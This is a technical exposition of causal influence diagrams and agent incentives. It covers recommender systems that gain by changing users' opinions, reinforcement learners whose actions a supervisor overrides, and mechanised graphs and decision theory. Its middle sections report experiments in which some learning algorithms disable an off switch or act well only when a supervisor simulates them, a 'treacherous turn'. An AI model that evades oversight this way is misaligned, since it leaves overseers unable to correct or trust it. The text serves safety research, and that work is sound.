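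A designer, though, needs to consider more than the platform's current options. News events, election campaigns and other websites also change people's opinions, and a redesign may change what the platform itself can do. Whether clicks would change with opinion in those cases depends on an arrow that canonical form lets the modeller leave out. Carey and colleagues also cite Miller, Milli and Hardt, who argue that inferring incentives requires causal assumptions.

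Much of the disagreement disappears if some real procedure comes close to setting users' opinions and nothing else. The nested counterfactual gives each user the opinion that user would have had after another post, but an experimenter does not need to know these individual opinions when the mediation formula applies. In the small recommender, she could make a randomly chosen fifth of users interested in politics and the others uninterested, then show everyone the political post. The click rate would be 0.2, even if the chosen fifth were not the people who were originally interested.

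When no such procedure exists, Heckerman and Shachter's argument is stronger. An argument that changes someone's politics may also tire or annoy them, so it is unclear what "changing opinion alone" would mean. The formal definition still gives an answer for any SCIM, but that answer depends on the function the modeller chose for circumstances that nobody can bring about. A recanting witness makes this worse, because even perfect interventions on every variable would not determine whether the incentive exists.

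### Rewarding predicted clicks

To remove the incentive on opinion, a designer has to break the path from posts through influenced opinions to the reward. Carey and colleagues see little hope of stopping posts from influencing opinions, so they change the reward from actual clicks to the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts can still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to show posts that people want.

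This works well in the small recommender. If a fifth of users are originally interested in politics, the predicted click rate is 0.2 for the political post and 0.8 for the apolitical one, so the system now shows the apolitical post and changes nobody's mind. The real click rate falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

If 70 per cent of users are interested originally, the predicted rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the system shows the political post. This still converts the other 30 per cent, but it doesn't increase the system's reward, which would be 0.7 whatever happened to their opinions. The redesign has removed the incentive to change opinions, but the side effect is as large as it was under the old reward.

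A system that could choose posts for each user and had an accurate profile of every user would avoid this side effect, because it would show the political post only to people who were already interested. It could still have other side effects. For example, a steady supply of political posts might make those people more extreme, and nothing in the new reward would discourage that.

The prediction must also be about the original user. Suppose the platform trains its click predictor on old records, in which the political post made everyone interested and everyone clicked it. The predictor will give the political post a score of 1, and the system will show it again, although the diagram has no arrow from influenced opinions to the reward. Carey and colleagues warn about such *proxies*. The absence of an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if an incentive on another variable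 leads to the same decisions.

They suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Everitt and colleagues similarly propose predicting how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. This removes the influence of earlier posts, but it would not be enough in the small recommender, where a post changes the user's opinion before the user decides whether to click on it. Even in a trial with one post per user, everyone would click.

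Keeping the predictor up to date can bring the problem back. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case in reinforcement learning, in which an *actor* chooses actions to get a good score from a *critic*, and the critic is trained to predict the real reward. The actor then behaves as though it had an incentive to control the state of the world, although it has none under the single-agent criterion. In the redesigned recommender, the click predictor corresponds to the critic. If the platform keeps retraining it to match real clicks, posts that win more clicks by changing opinions will come to receive high scores.

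A similar problem arises if the system chooses posts every day. Today's influenced opinions become tomorrow's original opinions, which a new profile will record. If the designers reward each day's choice only with that day's predicted clicks, today's posts cannot increase that reward through tomorrow's profile. If they train the system for its total reward over a month, today's posts can increase the total this way. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to apply the single-decision theory to repeated decisions. One can hold all the other decisions to fixed policies, or treat the whole policy as a single decision. The second approach reveals a path from the policy through opinions to later profiles and rewards, but it no longer shows which day's decision has the incentive.

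They also mention *path-specific objectives* for recommenders. One such objective would reward the system for the clicks it would get if opinion behaved as though the system had shown some standard post. If the standard is the apolitical post, the rewards are the values in the left-hand column of the earlier table, so the system would choose the apolitical post. But like the redesign based on predicted clicks, it would be indifferent to unrewarded changes in opinion. And if mood is a recanting witness, the designers cannot calculate the objective from experiments, because it is the same nested counterfactual that the two rules for mood left undetermined.

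### Effects that the system has no reason to cause

An instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a variable has no influence on utility, all optimal policies may affect it in the same way without any such incentive. After the redesign, for example, 30 per cent of users become interested in politics as a side effect.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, the later version of Carey and colleagues' paper, therefore adds *impact incentives*, which concern the variables that an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise". This notion is more relevant to a designer who cares about users' opinions for their own sake. It applies whether or not changing opinions helps the system meet its objective, so a redesign that only removes that benefit is not enough.

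In the small recommender with the new reward, whether opinions change depends on the share of users who are interested from the start, 20 or 70 per cent, but the diagram is the same in both cases. We can therefore use the graphical criterion to show that the system does not gain from changing opinions, whatever the users are like, but we need facts about the users to show that it leaves their opinions alone. The size of the change also depends on the baseline. When 70 per cent of users are interested from the start, the political post changes the opinions of 30 per cent compared with the apolitical post, but it would change none compared with a platform that already showed everyone political posts.

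## A learner whose actions are overridden: the chosen action and the executed action

In the recommender example, users saw whichever post the system chose. In other systems, the chosen action may not be carried out. For example, a safety driver may grab the wheel of a self-driving car, a program may block a robot arm's dangerous movements, or a worn motor may fail to respond. "The decision" could then mean either of two variables, the action the system selects or the action that takes effect.

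*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The paper shows that common learning algorithms respond differently to the same override. Some in effect optimise over selected actions, while others treat a selected action as if it were certain to be executed.

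### Two actions and two interventions

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the learner is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P_S(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

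In an MDP, the selected action always takes effect. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption in their *modified-action Markov decision process* (MAMDP), which adds one function, P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes effect in state s if the learner has policy π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting distribution of executed actions the *empirical policy*. If P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), the model is an ordinary MDP.

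P_A depends on the whole policy, so the model can include a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in other states, or inspects the neural network that computes the policy, before letting the learner act. The model also covers a fixed list of forbidden actions, damage to a robot, and errors from compressing a policy to fit on small hardware.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which pays 10, or a long route, which pays 7. Whenever the robot selects the short route, a supervisor tosses a coin and stops the robot on heads, so that it earns nothing. Let D be the selected action, X the executed action and U the payoff:

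- X = stop if D = short and the coin lands heads, and X = D otherwise.
- U = 10 if X = short, 7 if X = long, and 0 if X = stop.

The intervention do(D = short) makes the robot select the short route but keeps the supervisor's function, so the expected payoff is 5. The intervention do(X = short) replaces the supervisor's function with a constant, so the robot completes the short route even when the coin lands heads, and the payoff is 10. For the long route, both interventions give 7.

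The best choice therefore depends on which diagram we use:

- The *override diagram* is D → X → U, with the coin toss as the noise of X. It compares 5 with 7, so the long route is better.
- The *no-override diagram* is D → U, which treats the selected action as executed. It compares 10 with 7, so the short route is better.

Only the override diagram describes the robot's surroundings. A robot that optimises according to the no-override diagram chooses the short route and earns 5 on average, because the supervisor still stops half its trips. But Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and they warn that this structure may differ from that of the process generating the algorithm's data. The no-override diagram can therefore be the right one for predicting what a robot will learn, even though it leaves out the supervisor.

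### How the update rule determines the diagram

*Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every step it updates the entry for the action that took effect:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/N)(R + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where N counts how often a has taken effect in s. The robot's problem has only one step, so each entry is just the average reward after that executed action. When the supervisor stops the robot, the program updates the entry for "stop" and leaves the entry for "short" alone. The entries approach 10, 7 and 0, and the robot keeps selecting the short route however often the supervisor stops it.

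An *evolution strategy* tries many variants of a policy and compares their total rewards, without using such a table. Policies that select the short route earn 5 and policies that select the long route earn 7, so it settles on the long route.

*Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses the learner's next action in its update instead of the best one. When the chosen and executed actions can differ, "the next action" is ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt therefore define two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action.

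A second step is needed to see the difference. Suppose the robot first chooses a road at a fork. On the short road it must then choose between continuing, which pays 10, and turning back, which pays nothing. The supervisor replaces half of all choices to continue with turning back. Ignoring discounting, the algorithms value the short road as follows:

| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Value of the short road | Road chosen |
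|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | highest entry in the table | 10 | short |
| Virtual Sarsa | entry for an action drawn from the policy | 10 | short |
| Empirical Sarsa | entry for the action that takes effect | 5 | long |
| Evolution strategy | does not; compares whole policies | 5 | long |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the MDP without overrides, whatever P_A is. The proof assumes that every action takes effect infinitely often in every state and, for Virtual Sarsa, that the policy eventually selects only the actions with the highest estimated values. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong showed that temporary interruptions do not change what Q-learning converges to. Langlois and Everitt's result extends theirs to overrides that depend on the policy in any way.

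Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so in the one-step problem it would select the short route, as Q-learning does. Its objective can also lack a solution. In Langlois and Everitt's example, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the learner choose again, with γ = 0.9. The override replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy selects action 3 with probability 1. If the policy sometimes selects action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should always select action 3. But once it does, the override applies to its next choice, and action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Action 1 is then better, so no policy is optimal by its own estimates.

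### Two ways to avoid an override

A learning algorithm can respond to overrides only if training under a different override rule would produce a different policy. In the terms of the earlier sections, there must be a response incentive on P_A. To represent this, Langlois and Everitt add P_A to the diagram as a variable, with an arrow to the policy. They then distinguish two ways in which a policy could gain reward by avoiding overrides:

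- With an *adversarial state incentive*, the policy steers towards states where overrides interfere less, for example by disabling an off switch.
- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, the policy itself changes so as not to trigger the override. For example, it might behave well only when a supervisor is testing it.

An algorithm that maximises reward directly, such as an evolution strategy, can have both incentives. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither, because P_A has no effect on reward in the diagram of their objective. Empirical Sarsa can have only the state incentive. Langlois and Everitt draw its diagram for a single step, with later behaviour fixed, because its full objective is not a well-defined optimisation problem.

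The arrow from P_A to the policy is easy to misread as meaning that the learner observes P_A when it acts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore redraws the model with a selected action D_t and a possibly overridden action X_t at each step. In this diagram, the agent must select an action before it can see whether someone will override it. A second graph, which adds nodes for the functions that determine the variables, shows the override rule's influence on the policy.

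### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt test the four algorithms in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. It can then complete the task properly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for a reward of 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner gets a reward of −3.

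Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the expected reward per episode, calculated from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

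The policy the supervisor wants, which chooses reality and always completes the task, would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with this policy because of the order in which the program broke ties, then learned policies that earned less. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, but it needed orders of magnitude more training data. Langlois and Everitt compare its behaviour to a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during testing so that its supervisors will let it act where more is at stake. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

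Langlois and Everitt also use two grid environments by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner permanently unless the learner first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the learner can drink whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking gives a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the learner's chosen action 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. For each algorithm, the final policies agreed across all runs (15 according to the main text, 10 according to the appendix). The Virtual Sarsa result is the least secure, because its average chance of disabling the switch rose at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this rise to instability from a fixed learning rate.

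A further one-step experiment confirms that Empirical Sarsa ignores an override of the current action. The three actions have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours actions the policy is unlikely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the action with reward 1 and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy mostly selected the worst action, which made the best one more likely to be executed, and earned 0.55. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. It divided its choices almost equally between the two better actions and earned −0.54. They leave identifying its objective in this setting to future work.

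### Noise that lasts

If the robot makes a delivery every day instead of just one, the diagram has variables D_t, X_t and U_t for each day t. Each X_t has its own exogenous variable, that day's coin toss, and a SCIM requires these tosses to be independent.

Suppose instead that the supervisor tosses the coin only once, before the first day, and follows the result every day. The chance of an override on any given day is still one half, so records of a single day would look the same, but the best policy can differ. Over three days, always taking the long route earns 21 under either rule. The robot could also start with the short route and switch to the long one as soon as the supervisor stops it. With a new toss each day, this plan earns 17.5 on average. With a single toss, it earns 30 if the supervisor lets the robot pass and 0 + 7 + 7 = 14 if not. The average is 22, so trying the short route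 first is better than always taking the long one.

The noise terms for the three days are now identical, so they are not independent. As with the gene in the doctor's example, we have to make whatever connects the noise terms a variable. We add the supervisor's rule W, with the single coin toss as its noise, and draw an arrow from W to each X_t. Langlois and Everitt do something similar in the off-switch environment. In the original version, once the supervisor had stopped the learner, the learner stayed stopped until the end of the episode, so the override depended on the past. They added a square to the grid, moved the learner there at the first interruption, and had the supervisor stop it whenever it was on that square, so that the override depended only on the current state.

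Benthall and Lujan treat lasting noise in the same way in their *structural causal decision process* (SCDP). They start with a model of one period whose inputs have no probability distribution. They then specify which end-of-period variables become the next period's inputs and which variable is the discount factor. Each period has fresh random shocks, and anything that lasts is a state variable. For example, a consumer's income might follow y′ = ρy + ε, where next period's income y′ depends on this period's income y and a new shock ε.

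In another of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer's income changes in both lasting and temporary ways, but she sees only her total resources, so she can't tell which kind of change has occurred. Similarly, the robot sees whether the supervisor stops it, but not the supervisor's rule. An SCDP does not assume that the agent remembers the past, so the modeller has to add any memory as a variable. Without memory, the robot can earn at most 21 over three days. To earn 22, it only needs to remember whether the supervisor has ever stopped it. They also let an agent give up some of its earnings for a more accurate memory, and the robot should give up at most 1 for this one.

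The variables that connect two periods form a *bridge*. In the simplest example, the bridge contains only the consumer's savings. If she also forms habits, so that high spending now makes the same spending less satisfying later, the bridge must include her past spending. If the agent's later observations and decisions d-separate the bridge from later utilities, one can find the best later policy first and then work backwards. With 100 possible policies in each period and five possible values for the bridge, this takes about 600 calculations instead of 10,000. The robot's problem does not meet this condition, because the hidden rule W still affects tomorrow's payoff through tomorrow's executed action.

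Noise can also affect several variables at once. Bareinboim and colleagues model a shop in which an operating error affects the day's order, the day's profit and the next day's stock. Their definition of an SCM allows this shared noise, but a SCIM does not. Each of these variables is either 0 or 1. In the existing manager's records, the average profit is 0.1 whatever the stock and the order. If an agent set the order by intervention, the error would still affect profit but not the order. By their equations, the average profit would then be 0.82 when the order and the stock have the same value and 0.18 when they differ. Someone who treated the records as interventional data would wrongly conclude that the order makes no difference to profit.

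### Reading the diagram off the training setup

A designer might reply that she doesn't need to guess which diagram applies, because she wrote the training program and knows where the override happens, which action the program records and how it updates its estimates.

For the robot with a new coin toss each day, she is right, and she can also choose the diagram. If the program records the selected action instead of the executed one, stopped trips count against the short route. The short route's entry falls to 5, and Q-learning selects the long route. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the action before it is modified makes the override part of the environment. A designer could use this to make Q-learning avoid the whisky while still treating the off switch as an override, and so behave well in both environments. But this works only if the override depends only on the policy's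 behaviour in the current state. In Simulation-Oversight it depends on what the policy would do in another state, so recording the selected action is not enough.

The designer also has to know which features of the algorithm matter. An algorithm can be *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently using, and still ignore overrides, as Virtual Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues had reasonably suggested that Sarsa responds to overrides because it is on-policy, while Q-learning is *off-policy* and learns about the best policy. Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorems cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action, and some algorithms, such as REINFORCE, fall outside their classification.

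The program may not show why a human supervisor intervenes. Suppose she stops the robot exactly when the short route is icy, which is half the time, and that completing it on ice would cost 30. There are now three different averages for the short route:

- Selecting it earns 5, because the supervisor stops the robot on ice.
- Trips on which the robot actually completes it earn 10, because they all happen on dry days.
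- If an intervention made the robot complete it every day, it would earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10.

With the same training program, Q-learning on executed actions still learns the value 10, but this is no longer the effect of do(X = short), because ice now affects both the override and the payoff. Their noise terms are therefore dependent unless ice is a variable in the model. If the designer adds ice to the robot's observations, the robot still never completes the short route on ice, so it cannot learn how bad that would be, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Random exploration doesn't help, because the supervisor overrides exploratory actions too.

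The redesigned recommender had a similar problem, since a click predictor trained on old records can reward posts for changing opinions. How users respond to posts determines how such a predictor scores them, but the diagram does not show this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of graphical analysis is reliable only if, apart from the decisions, no function in the model depends on another. They list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this doubt affects.

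Kenton and colleagues propose checking a diagram by experiment. The robot's designer could do this by changing how often the supervisor intervenes and then retraining the robot. If the supervisor stops a fraction q of short trips at random, selecting the short route is worth 10(1 − q). A learner that optimises the override diagram will therefore change routes when q passes 0.3, while one that optimises the no-override diagram will select the short route at any q below 1. The robot must be retrained for every value of q, and they see the most promise for their method where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

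## A signal that is changed: interventions before and after the policy is set

An agent has to guess whether a hidden state S is 0 or 1. Both are equally likely, and the agent sees a signal X that matches the state 90 per cent of the time. Its best policy is to guess whatever the signal shows. Now someone inverts the signal, so that it shows 0 instead of 1 and 1 instead of 0. If the agent keeps its policy, it is right only 10 per cent of the time. If it learns of the change before choosing its policy, it guesses the opposite of the signal and is right 90 per cent of the time, as before.

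The inversion is the same soft intervention in both cases, with the same new function for X and the same noise. So the notation do(...) does not specify whether the agent may choose its policy again.

The standard definition gives the first answer, because it treats the policy as one of the functions that an intervention on X does not change. To get the second answer, we have to first change the SCIM and then add an optimal policy.

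### Variables that stand for functions

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents both cases in one graph. It gives every variable an extra parent, a *mechanism variable*, whose value is the rule that governs the original variable. For a chance or utility variable V, the mechanism variable Θ_V holds the probabilities of V given its parents. For a decision D, the mechanism variable Π_D holds the agent's decision rule, which is the whole policy if there is only one decision. The paper calls the original variables *object-level* variables and the enlarged diagram a *mechanised graph*.

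In the signal example, the object-level arrows are S → X → D → U and S → U. The mechanised graph adds an arrow from each mechanism variable to its own variable, and arrows into Π_D from the mechanisms that matter to the agent when it chooses a policy. Here there are three:

- Θ_S → Π_D. If the state were 1 in 95 per cent of cases, the agent should ignore the signal and always guess 1.
- Θ_X → Π_D. If someone inverts the signal, the agent should invert its guesses.
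- Θ_U → Π_D. If someone paid for wrong guesses, the agent should also invert them.

The last arrow runs against the direction of the object-level arrows, because the way guesses earn rewards affects how the agent guesses.

We can find such arrows with the d-separation test from the grade predictor. Θ_V matters to an optimal agent only if it can still carry information about a utility downstream of D once we know D and the agent's observations. Changing the proportion of women among the applicants, for example, gives an optimal grade predictor no reason to change its policy. (Hammond and colleagues also use a broader test, which includes mechanisms that affect how likely each observation is.)

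Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, whose physical relationship is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. A policy violates this assumption whenever the agent adapts to its surroundings. Hammond and colleagues describe this adaptation with *rationality relations*, which list the decision rules an agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. A setting may have several such rules, because an agent can be indifferent between two of them. The rules need not be optimal, so the same graph can describe an agent that settles for a good enough result.

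### Before and after the policy

A *post-policy intervention* changes an object-level variable after the agents have settled their policies, so they cannot adapt. A *pre-policy intervention* changes a mechanism variable, and its effects pass along the arrows into the agents' decision rules. If we invert the signal, the agent's decision is right 10 per cent of the time when the intervention is post-policy and 90 per cent when it is pre-policy.

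Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in when they happen, despite their names. If someone rewired the signal a year before the agent chose its policy and the agent never found out, the intervention would still be post-policy.

They also remark that with a single agent, a soft intervention on a variable is essentially equivalent to a change to its mechanism. This seems too strong. The signal example has only one agent, but the two interventions give different results under their definitions, because the arrow from Θ_X to Π_D lets the agent adapt only to the mechanism change.

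With several agents, one agent may respond to a change in another's behaviour. Hammond and colleagues use the economist Michael Spence's example of a worker who decides whether to go to university. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A firm deciding whether to hire the worker sees their education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from being hired, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

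Suppose the government sends either all workers to university or half of them, chosen by lottery. Hammond and colleagues calculate the worker's average payoff for secret compulsion and for a public lottery. The other two entries follow from the same payoffs.

| Intervention | The firm does not know | The firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of them | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

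If the firm knows about the compulsion, it hires everyone, because a degree now reveals nothing about temperament. If it doesn't know, it keeps the policy it had. The game has several *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which each side does as well as it can given the other's policy. In one of them no worker goes to university, so the firm never meets a graduate and may have any policy towards graduates. If that policy is to reject them, secret compulsion lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.5. The model therefore gives a range of answers even when we know all its probabilities and payoffs.

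Counterfactual questions about a change of policy raise a further problem if the agent chooses at random. Suppose it tossed a coin to make its guess, and we ask what it would have guessed in the same case under another random policy. We have to decide whether the two policies share a coin. Hammond and colleagues assume they don't. They give the agent an independent source of randomness for every decision rule and every possible observation, so a guess under one policy gives no information about a guess under another. This is their default when nothing else is known, and they point out that infinitely many functions fit the same probabilities and that the choice among them can affect the answer.

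### When only some agents know

Every agent knows about a pre-policy intervention, and none knows about a post-policy one. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, also allow cases in between, where each agent can know about any subset of the changes. They build all interventions from four operations: replacing the rule of an object-level variable, replacing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one.

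They prove that these operations are enough for any intervention, and that one can arrange any pattern of knowledge as a sequence in which some agents choose their policies for the game as it stands, then the game changes, then other agents choose, and so on. Because a later step may undo an earlier one, the sequence can represent an agent who believes in a change that never takes effect.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Alice and Bob. If both cooperate, each gets one year in jail, and if both defect, each gets two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total.

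Now someone abolishes the sentence for mutual cooperation and tells only Alice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria in the game Alice sees, but only mutual defection is an equilibrium in the game Bob sees. Suppose Alice cooperates or defects with equal probability and Bob defects. Their total is then ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years on average, so the more lenient rule has increased their expected time in jail. The total is the same if the leniency is a lie told to Alice, because Bob never cooperates.

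The result depends on a tie. If Bob cooperated, Alice would go free whether she cooperated or defected, and if he defected, she would be better off defecting. A cautious Alice would therefore always defect, and the total would stay at four years.

### What the incentive definitions assume about the policy

The incentive definitions of Everitt and colleagues differ in whether the agent may choose its policy again after an intervention. For value of control, it may. Suppose the signal is broken and matches the state only half the time. One optimal policy is to ignore it and always guess 1. Repairing the signal so that it always matches the state doesn't help the agent if it keeps this policy. But if the agent knows about the repair, it can follow the signal and raise its accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, so the signal has value of control.

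The definition of a response incentive, by contrast, holds an optimal policy fixed while the signal is changed. In the original example, the agent responds to the signal because it would guess 1 if someone set the signal to 1, and 0 if someone set it to 0. The definition describes an agent that treats the new value as it would an ordinary signal. An agent that knew about the intervention would have no reason to follow the signal, since a signal that someone has fixed carries no information about the state.

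The definition of an instrumental control incentive also holds an optimal policy fixed. The small recommender keeps showing the political post even when opinions change as though it had shown the apolitical one. The test of intention that Everitt and colleagues compare with their own definition depends on whether the system would then switch posts. This is in effect a pre-policy version of the same question, which is why the two tests can disagree about one model.

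### Agents as systems that would adapt

So far the modeller has decided which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to discover them by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would choose another policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

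The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, so choosing right earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average and choosing left earns 0.3. If someone moved the cheese to the left in 90 per cent of trials, a mouse that knew this would go left. With the cheese still usually on the right, the mouse would also go left if it knew that the ice usually sent it to the side it had not chosen.

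The experimenter makes the change in every trial so the mouse can discover it, then waits until the mouse's behaviour settles. This is an intervention on a mechanism. An object-level intervention changes a variable in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse cannot adapt to it. Measuring a mechanism also takes many trials, because one run to the right does not reveal the mouse's policy.

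The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other changes.
2. Find out which mechanism arrows are *terminal*, meaning that they show what the agent cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's rule still adapts after the experimenter has removed all effects of W on other variables, but stops adapting once she has removed all effects of V.
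3. Label the variables. V is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and W is a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

In the example, the experimenter could give the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse would then have no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The arrow from the mechanism of U to the mouse's policy is terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. This arrow also disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, so the procedure labels D as the decision.

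Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and includes at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never change policy without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
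- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is very strong for real animals, firms or learning programs. A mouse that has not yet learned where the cheese is, or that goes right out of habit, would look like a rock. The last assumption would require the experimenter to control every variable in the model as freely as she controls the cheese. Under weaker conditions the procedure can still find a decision, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

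Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive and give two cases in which it fails. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose preferences only the human knows, and both have the same utility. The procedure treats them as a single agent. In the other case, one agent's choice affects only another agent's utility. The first agent affects its own utility only through the other agent's response to its policy, and the procedure wrongly classifies its decision as a chance variable.

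The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility.

An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that designed it. Likewise, they treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because nobody updates the policy after training. This boundary is less clear if a fixed policy receives a description of its situation as an input, because its reaction to a changed description may look just like adaptation.

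The procedure also clarifies two earlier cases. For the recommender whose reward is predicted clicks, the mechanised graph shows a connection missing from the original diagram, from the way posts affect opinions, through the click predictor, to the system's policy. In the actor-critic system, the procedure finds two agents. A change in how actions affect the world alters the critic's policy directly and the actor's policy only through the critic's. A coarser diagram with a single agent is also correct, and in it the system has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world and the reward.

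### Predicting adaptation from behaviour

We can also use adaptation to work out what an agent believes. Suppose we tell the guessing agent that the state will be 1 with probability r, and we increase r from one half. An optimal agent follows the signal until r passes 0.9, and then always guesses 1. The value of r at which it switches shows that it believes the signal is right 90 per cent of the time.

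*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this idea. The agent is told about each intervention and responds with a policy. Its *regret* is the difference in utility between that policy and the best one for the changed environment. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet certain conditions, if the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The model is exact when δ is zero.

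The theorem assumes an agent that already adapts well, so it doesn't show that any particular system does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes the related criticism that assuming an agent performs well under interventions amounts to assuming it has a causal model of the world, so the proof that it has one risks being circular.

It is harder to predict how an agent will adapt if we have seen it only in familiar conditions. An agent that follows the signal when both states are equally likely must think the signal is right more often than not, but it could think the signal is right 55 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. We therefore can't tell how it would guess if the state were 1 in 70 per cent of cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI systems. It assumes that a structural causal model represents the system's beliefs, and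 derives general bounds on the system's choices in new environments. These bounds are like the limits on how many students would have attended another school, except that the unknown functions describe the agent's beliefs.

### A predictor that foresees the policy

In the examples so far, a change in the world leads to a change in the policy. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, part of the world depends on the policy. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99 per cent of previous cases put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if he predicted that you would take only that box.

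*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws the problem with a decision D, a prediction P and a utility U. Your decision rule Π_D affects the money by two routes. It determines what you do (Π_D → D → U), and it affects the predictor's rule for making his prediction (Π_D → Θ_P → P → U). An ordinary SCIM cannot represent the second route, because its functions cannot take the policy as an input.

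The intervention do(D = both) cuts the arrow from Π_D to D, so your action has no connection with the prediction. If the opaque box contains the million with probability m, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × m, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both boxes is therefore better, whatever m is.

An intervention on Π_D also changes the prediction. A policy of taking only the opaque box earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. A policy of taking both earns 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The best policy is therefore to take only the opaque box.

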